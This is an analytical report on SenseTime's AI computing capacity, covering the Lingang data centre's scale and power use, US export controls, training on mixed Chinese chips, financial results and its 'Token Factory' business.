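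The leading American developers have mostly stopped publishing their training compute, so a comparison for 2026 has to rely on extrapolation. The research group Epoch AI found in 2024 that the compute used for the largest runs was growing four to five times a year. Two more years of that growth would take the Llama figure to between 6 × 10^26 and 10^27 operations. All 48,000P would need 12 to 19 months to complete such a run, even if SenseTime served no customers and had all its computing power at one site. Unless growth has slowed sharply, SenseTime cannot train at the frontier through size alone, which may help explain why Xu Li now emphasises efficient architectures so much.

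### Why Shanghai wants it

At the opening, Xu Li called the centre a milestone in building "a universal infrastructure for AI innovation". ChatGPT had appeared by the time SenseTime joined a new alliance for AI computing in Lingang in June 2023, and Xu Li then spoke instead of "premium AGI infrastructure", according to Zhu (2023) in *AI computing resource to turn 'a public service' in Lingang*.

Officials had a somewhat different aim. At the alliance's launch, Tang Wenkan of Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission said AI computing would become "a public service like electricity and water today", available to researchers and small companies. Shanghai had by then announced 16 new city-level data centres, including SenseTime's. The two aims are compatible as long as there is spare capacity, but without it, serving local start-ups leaves fewer GPUs for training SenseNova.

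SenseTime alone reported 8.1 exaFLOPS in Lingang by spring 2024, more than the 5 exaFLOPS that officials in 2023 wanted the whole zone to reach by 2025. Zhuang reports that Shanghai now aims for 200,000P by 2027, up from about 120,000P, and Lingang is one of five areas due to receive new capacity. If SenseTime's centre has about 10,000P, it provides roughly 8% of the city's current total, which is substantial for one company's site but not enough to make Shanghai dependent on it. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission also describes a platform that connects computing centres across the Yangtze River Delta, which should make any single centre easier to replace.

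SenseTime often cites Lingang's "5A" rating as the first for an AI computing centre in China. The 2024 results announcement says the rating came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. A later company article says it came from the institute's parent, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Lingang received two more 5A certifications in 2026, for computing efficiency and for coordinating computing with energy use. The ratings show official approval of how SenseTime runs the centre, but they don't show how much of its capacity is used productively.

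### Electricity

Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the standard measure of a data centre's overhead, is the electricity used by the whole site divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. A perfect score is 1. SenseTime reported an annual average below 1.3 for Lingang in 2023, so cooling and other overheads added less than 30% to the computers' consumption. By 2025 it was below 1.28, according to SenseTime's *SenseCore Jointly Launches "Computing-Power-Electricity Synergy Platform" to Build Green AI Data Center* (2025). PUE does not measure how much computing the chips do with their electricity, so a site full of idle or inefficient GPUs can still score well.

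The centre's total consumption is harder to find, but it can be estimated from its planners' forecasts. They expected Lingang to use about 10% less power than an average Chinese data centre, saving 45 million kilowatt-hours a year. That implies consumption of about 400 million kilowatt-hours a year, or 46 megawatts on average, at its original size. SenseTime says its newer energy software saves 3 million kilowatt-hours a year, which would be less than 1% of that total.

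Most of the recent savings seem to come from buying electricity more cheaply. SenseTime and partners, including the investment arm of the battery maker CATL, developed a system that forecasts the site's demand every 15 minutes and revises its decisions every five. It can move computing jobs to suit the power supply, or draw on batteries when demand is high. The batteries at Lingang hold 36 megawatt-hours, enough to run the centre for about 45 minutes at the estimated load. Forecast accuracy rose from 88% in mid-2025 to 96% in the first half of 2026.

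SenseTime says the system cut the company's average electricity price by about 8% in that half-year and saved more than 12 million yuan. If both figures refer to the same bill, the bill would have been about 150 million yuan without the system. The saving equals about 1% of SenseTime's gross profit for the period, so it is useful but does little to change the economics of the data centres. Renewable sources supplied only 5.7% of the energy SenseTime used in 2025.

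## How has SenseTime obtained chips under US restrictions, and has the spending paid off?

SenseTime appears to have kept growing by keeping the foreign chips it already had, adding Chinese ones, and running hardware its partners own. Sales have risen a good deal as a result, but gross profit in 2025 was still below its 2022 level.

### What the US measures forbid

The US Commerce Department put SenseTime on its Entity List in October 2019 over the company's alleged involvement in the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Suppliers need a licence to sell a listed company any goods, software or technology that US export rules cover. Fortune (2019) reported that SenseTime publicly protested against the decision. The listing was still in effect in mid-2026, according to SpyLedger, which keeps files on surveillance companies.

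The US Treasury added SenseTime to a separate blacklist on 10 December 2021, which restricts investment rather than chip sales. Americans may not buy or sell the publicly traded securities of companies on it, or securities designed to give exposure to them, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). The blacklist does not freeze assets or ban ordinary trade. Its immediate effect was to delay SenseTime's Hong Kong share listing, according to the South China Morning Post, though the listing went ahead later that month.

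The chip export controls of October 2022 apply to China as a whole. They require a licence for chips above set performance levels, which were at first defined by both computing speed and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly, but the US restricted those chips too a year later. The controls also cover chipmaking equipment, which makes it harder for Chinese companies to produce alternatives. The US has sometimes loosened the rules, as in December 2025, when President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Such changes don't remove SenseTime from the Entity List, so its suppliers would still need a licence.

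The US restrictions don't stop a company from using chips already in China. SenseTime reported having 27,000 GPUs in early 2023 and had presumably bought most of them before the first chip controls began. It also quotes speed tests of a recent model on the A800, so it evidently has access to some A800s. It relied heavily on partners' sites for later growth, which it says helps it respond to changes in the supply chain. Its headline totals don't separate foreign chips from domestic ones, so the share of each is unknown.

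### Making Chinese chips work together

Developers usually write training code in a framework such as PyTorch, which breaks the work into basic operations like multiplying two matrices. Nvidia's chips run these operations using Nvidia's software, and each Chinese chipmaker has its own equivalent. SenseTime adopted DeepLink, a software layer that translates the operations for each type of chip, so engineers don't have to rewrite their code every time. The code may still run slowly on some chips.

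Mixing different chips in one training job is harder, because the chips have to finish each step together. Suppose half of a cluster's chips can do 300 units of work a second and the other half 200. If each chip gets the same amount of work, the fast ones wait for the slow ones, and the cluster reaches only 80% of its combined speed. The software has to give the faster chips more work and handle their different ways of exchanging data.

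SenseTime said in its 2024 results that it could run one job across 5,000 cards of mixed types at 95% of the efficiency of a cluster with a single type. If that is right, mixing cards reduces efficiency only slightly. But both this figure and the 90% acceleration efficiency SenseTime reported for 10,000 GPUs are relative, so they don't show how close the hardware came to its peak speed.

According to the same announcement, SenseTime can raise the "utilization rate" of large domestic clusters to 80%. This probably means that 80% of the chips are busy at any given time. It is very unlikely to mean that they run at 80% of peak speed, because Meta reached only 38% to 43% of peak when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on Nvidia's H100 chips. Keeping chips busy matters for a cloud business, but the figure shows little about how fast they are working.

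SenseTime's newest claim does concern the share of peak speed. The company says it can reach up to 2.5 times the chipmakers' own baseline on mainstream domestic chips. No job can exceed 100% of peak, so where the gain was 2.5 times, the baseline must have been 40% or lower. If SenseTime ended up at about 40%, close to Meta's result, the chipmaker had managed only about 16%. A large multiple may partly reflect how immature the original software was.

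SenseTime's wording suggests that it still prefers foreign chips for the hardest work. In its 2026 interim results, it distinguishes "domestic" from "advanced" compute and says the connections and memory of the advanced kind make it possible to train agents on long inputs. In reinforcement learning, SenseTime uses both kinds to generate the model's attempts at problems. This is sensible because separate attempts don't need thousands of chips to stay synchronised.

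All of these figures come from SenseTime, and there is little independent evidence on training with Chinese chips. SenseTime says it trained Kairos, a model that simulates the physical world, entirely on domestic clusters, but the version it describes has only 4 billion parameters. The best-documented large run is from Huawei, which makes the Ascend chips. In 2025 its researchers described training Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 of these chips. By the 6ND rule, that took about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, some 18 times as many as Chinchilla. However, the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips and had gone back to Nvidia's. I think large-scale training on Chinese chips was possible in 2025, at least with the chipmaker's engineers on hand, but not yet routine.

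The evidence is better for inference, because buyers are paying for it. *Token工厂站上资本风口，“AI卖铲人”盈利待考* (程, 2026) describes a commercial project in Wuxi with 1,536 Ascend chips.

### A commodity or a strategic asset?

In May 2024 Xu Bing spoke of a tenfold gap in compute with the US leaders, but said that in the long run compute would be "a commodity". The gap was probably wider for SenseTime alone. Meta planned to have 350,000 H100s by the end of that year, with a combined peak of nearly 350,000P, while SenseTime had reported 12,000P in March.

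If compute becomes a commodity, buyers can get it from any seller at about the same price, and owning a data centre brings no lasting advantage. That fits poorly with promoting Lingang as a strategic asset, unless the advantage is temporary or comes from running the machines more cheaply than others do. SenseTime's use of partners' hardware makes sense if Xu Bing is right, since there is little reason to own what will later be cheap. But he left the board in June 2025, so his remark is a poor guide to current policy.

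Xu Li has expressed a similar idea. In June 2026 he said that computing power should become "digital water and electricity", according to 东方财富网's *商汤宣布建大规模智算中心，徐立：要让算力化为“数字水电”* (2026). Utilities are commodities, but cities depend on them, so the comparison still allows computing power to have strategic value. Two months later, he said in SenseTime's results release that lower token costs would give the company "cost‑based pricing power", an argument that rests more on efficiency than on the amount of hardware.

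Chips were still scarce in autumn 2026. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly price for Nvidia's B300 chip by about 21%, to $9.50, from 1 October, according to 财联社's *尝到甜头之后 一批港股公司开始争建“Token工厂”* (2026). As long as this scarcity lasts, the chips a company already has are valuable.

### Hong Kong and Saudi Arabia

SenseTime and Hong Kong Science Park plan to build a data centre that uses Chinese chips. *Hong Kong Science Park, SenseTime partner to build home-grown AI data centre* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the partners aim to reach 40,000P by 2030, in three stages. That would add more than 80% to the 48,000P SenseTime operated in August 2026. The partners signed a memorandum of understanding in June and expected to finish the first stage by the end of the year, according to *【AI基建】商湯夥科技園港建國產智算中心* (Now財經, 2026). SenseTime did not mention the centre in its November business update.

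Xu Li described the Hong Kong project as a bridge that would help Chinese chips and models reach foreign markets. The project is therefore at least partly a showcase, and much of its capacity may never go towards training SenseNova.

The Saudi project is further along. SenseTime says it has deployed a cluster there, the first outside China to use Chinese chips. It calls the approach "asset-light", which suggests that others paid for much of the hardware. SenseTime does not give the cluster's capacity, so it could be a substantial data centre or a demonstration.

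### What the spending returned

The table gives SenseTime's results in billions of yuan. The last row covers only six months.

| Period | Revenue | Generative AI revenue | Gross margin | Net profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3.81 | 0.39 | 66.8% | −6.09 |
| 2023 | 3.41 | 1.18 | 44.1% | −6.49 |
| 2024 | 3.77 | 2.40 | 42.9% | −4.31 |
| 2025 | 5.01 | 3.63 | 41.0% | −1.78 |
| First half of 2026 | 2.91 | 2.33 | 41.4% | +0.62 |

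Generative AI revenue grew about ninefold in three years, but the new business is much less profitable per yuan of sales than the old one was. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, fell by more than 22 percentage points in 2023, partly because of data-centre costs. As a result, gross profit fell from about 2.5 billion yuan in 2022 to 2.1 billion in 2025, despite far higher revenue. KrASIA's *SenseTime narrows losses in 2025 as generative AI drives growth* also links a smaller fall in gross margin in 2025 to the heavy infrastructure behind generative AI.

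Data-centre costs have since risen faster than sales. In the first half of 2026, data-centre operations and depreciation accounted for 529 million yuan of the cost of sales, up from 167 million a year earlier, while generative AI revenue rose by 28%. Gross margin still improved because SenseTime spent less on hardware and subcontractors. Some of the increase in data-centre costs may come from SenseTime moving existing servers from research to customer work, since its total depreciation rose much less than the part charged to sales.

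SenseTime's first net profit, 617 million yuan in that half-year, depended heavily on investment gains. The company recorded 1.25 billion yuan of net unrealised gains on financial assets after several AI companies in which it holds shares went public. Its adjusted result, which excludes such gains, was a loss of 386 million yuan. That loss would have been about 907 million yuan without a 521 million yuan gain from disposing of subsidiaries.

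The business did improve, though. Gross profit fell short of research, selling and administrative expenses by 2.08 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 and by 1.34 billion a year later. About 40% of the improvement came from higher gross profit and the rest from lower expenses, mainly on staff.

Generative AI revenue does not measure the return on SenseTime's computing power. The category combines infrastructure rental, model access and applications such as office assistants, which customers may buy because the software is good. Partners own some of the computing power and presumably take a share of the income. SenseTime also uses some computing power for its own research, which brings in no revenue directly. Calculating the return on Lingang would require the centre's own revenue, operating costs and later investment, none of which SenseTime reports separately in its results.

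### The Token Factory

SenseTime's "Token Factory" label for SenseCore reflects a different way of charging. 程 explains that a traditional cloud company rents out chips by the hour, whereas a token factory charges for what a model produces. This determines who gains from efficiency. Suppose a chip costs 20 yuan an hour to run and produces 10 million tokens an hour, or 2 yuan per million. If better software makes it 2.5 times as productive, the cost falls to 0.8 yuan per million. Under hourly rental the customer gets that saving, but a token seller can keep it until competitors force prices down. The seller also pays for idle chips.

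SenseCore handled 2.4 trillion tokens a day in July, about 22 times as many as a year earlier. 程 puts China's total at more than 140 trillion a day in March, so SenseTime's share would be around 2% if both figures count tokens the same way. Its customers include four outside developers of foundation models.

Token volume alone is a poor guide to profit because token prices vary so much. At an illustrative price of 1 yuan per million tokens, October's 6 trillion tokens a day would bring in about 2.2 billion yuan a year, and a price war that halved the price would halve that revenue. According to The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026), Chinese sellers must choose between higher prices, which protect margins and ration scarce computing power, and lower prices, which win customers.

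Some doubt that the business is profitable. *Token生意火了，但头部中间商还没赚到钱* ("The token business is hot, but the leading middlemen haven't made money yet"), published by 钛媒体 in November 2026, discusses specialist firms such as SiliconFlow and Infinigence. Unlike them, SenseTime has its own models and a large computer vision business, but it was also unprofitable on an adjusted basis in the first half of the year.

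SenseTime's later figures are the best evidence so far against the sceptics. Subtracting the first half from the nine-month totals in its November update gives third-quarter revenue of about 880 million yuan, up nearly 60% from a year earlier, and a gross margin of about 50%, up from about 42%. Generative AI revenue more than doubled in the quarter. These are large improvements, and they came while computing power was getting more expensive. But this is only one quarter, and the update includes no profit figure, so it remains unclear whether the Token Factory covers its full costs.

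### How good is SenseNova?

SenseNova is currently strongest in images. SenseTime reports that SenseNova U1 Pro ranked behind only OpenAI's GPT Image 2 series on the DesignArena leaderboard in November 2026.

SenseTime's standing in general language and reasoning is harder to establish. SenseNova 5.5 tied with DeepSeek V3 for first place in China in the 2024 annual report of SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, and SenseTime says version 6.5 led the country in December 2025. Those results are old for this field. SenseTime released the full version of SenseNova 6.8 Flash, a model for office and design work, on 2 November 2026, according to TechNode's *SenseTime launches SenseNova 6.8 Flash for office and design workflows* (2026). The company says it is among the leading "Flash-class" models but does not name the benchmarks.

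In August SenseTime said that a smaller version, 6.8 Flash-Lite, had beaten DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna on several tests of office work. The first two are their developers' faster, cheaper models, so even a clear win would not mean that SenseNova matches those companies' best systems. Such a win would matter more for the Token Factory, where a cheap model that does routine office work may earn more than one that leads the rankings.
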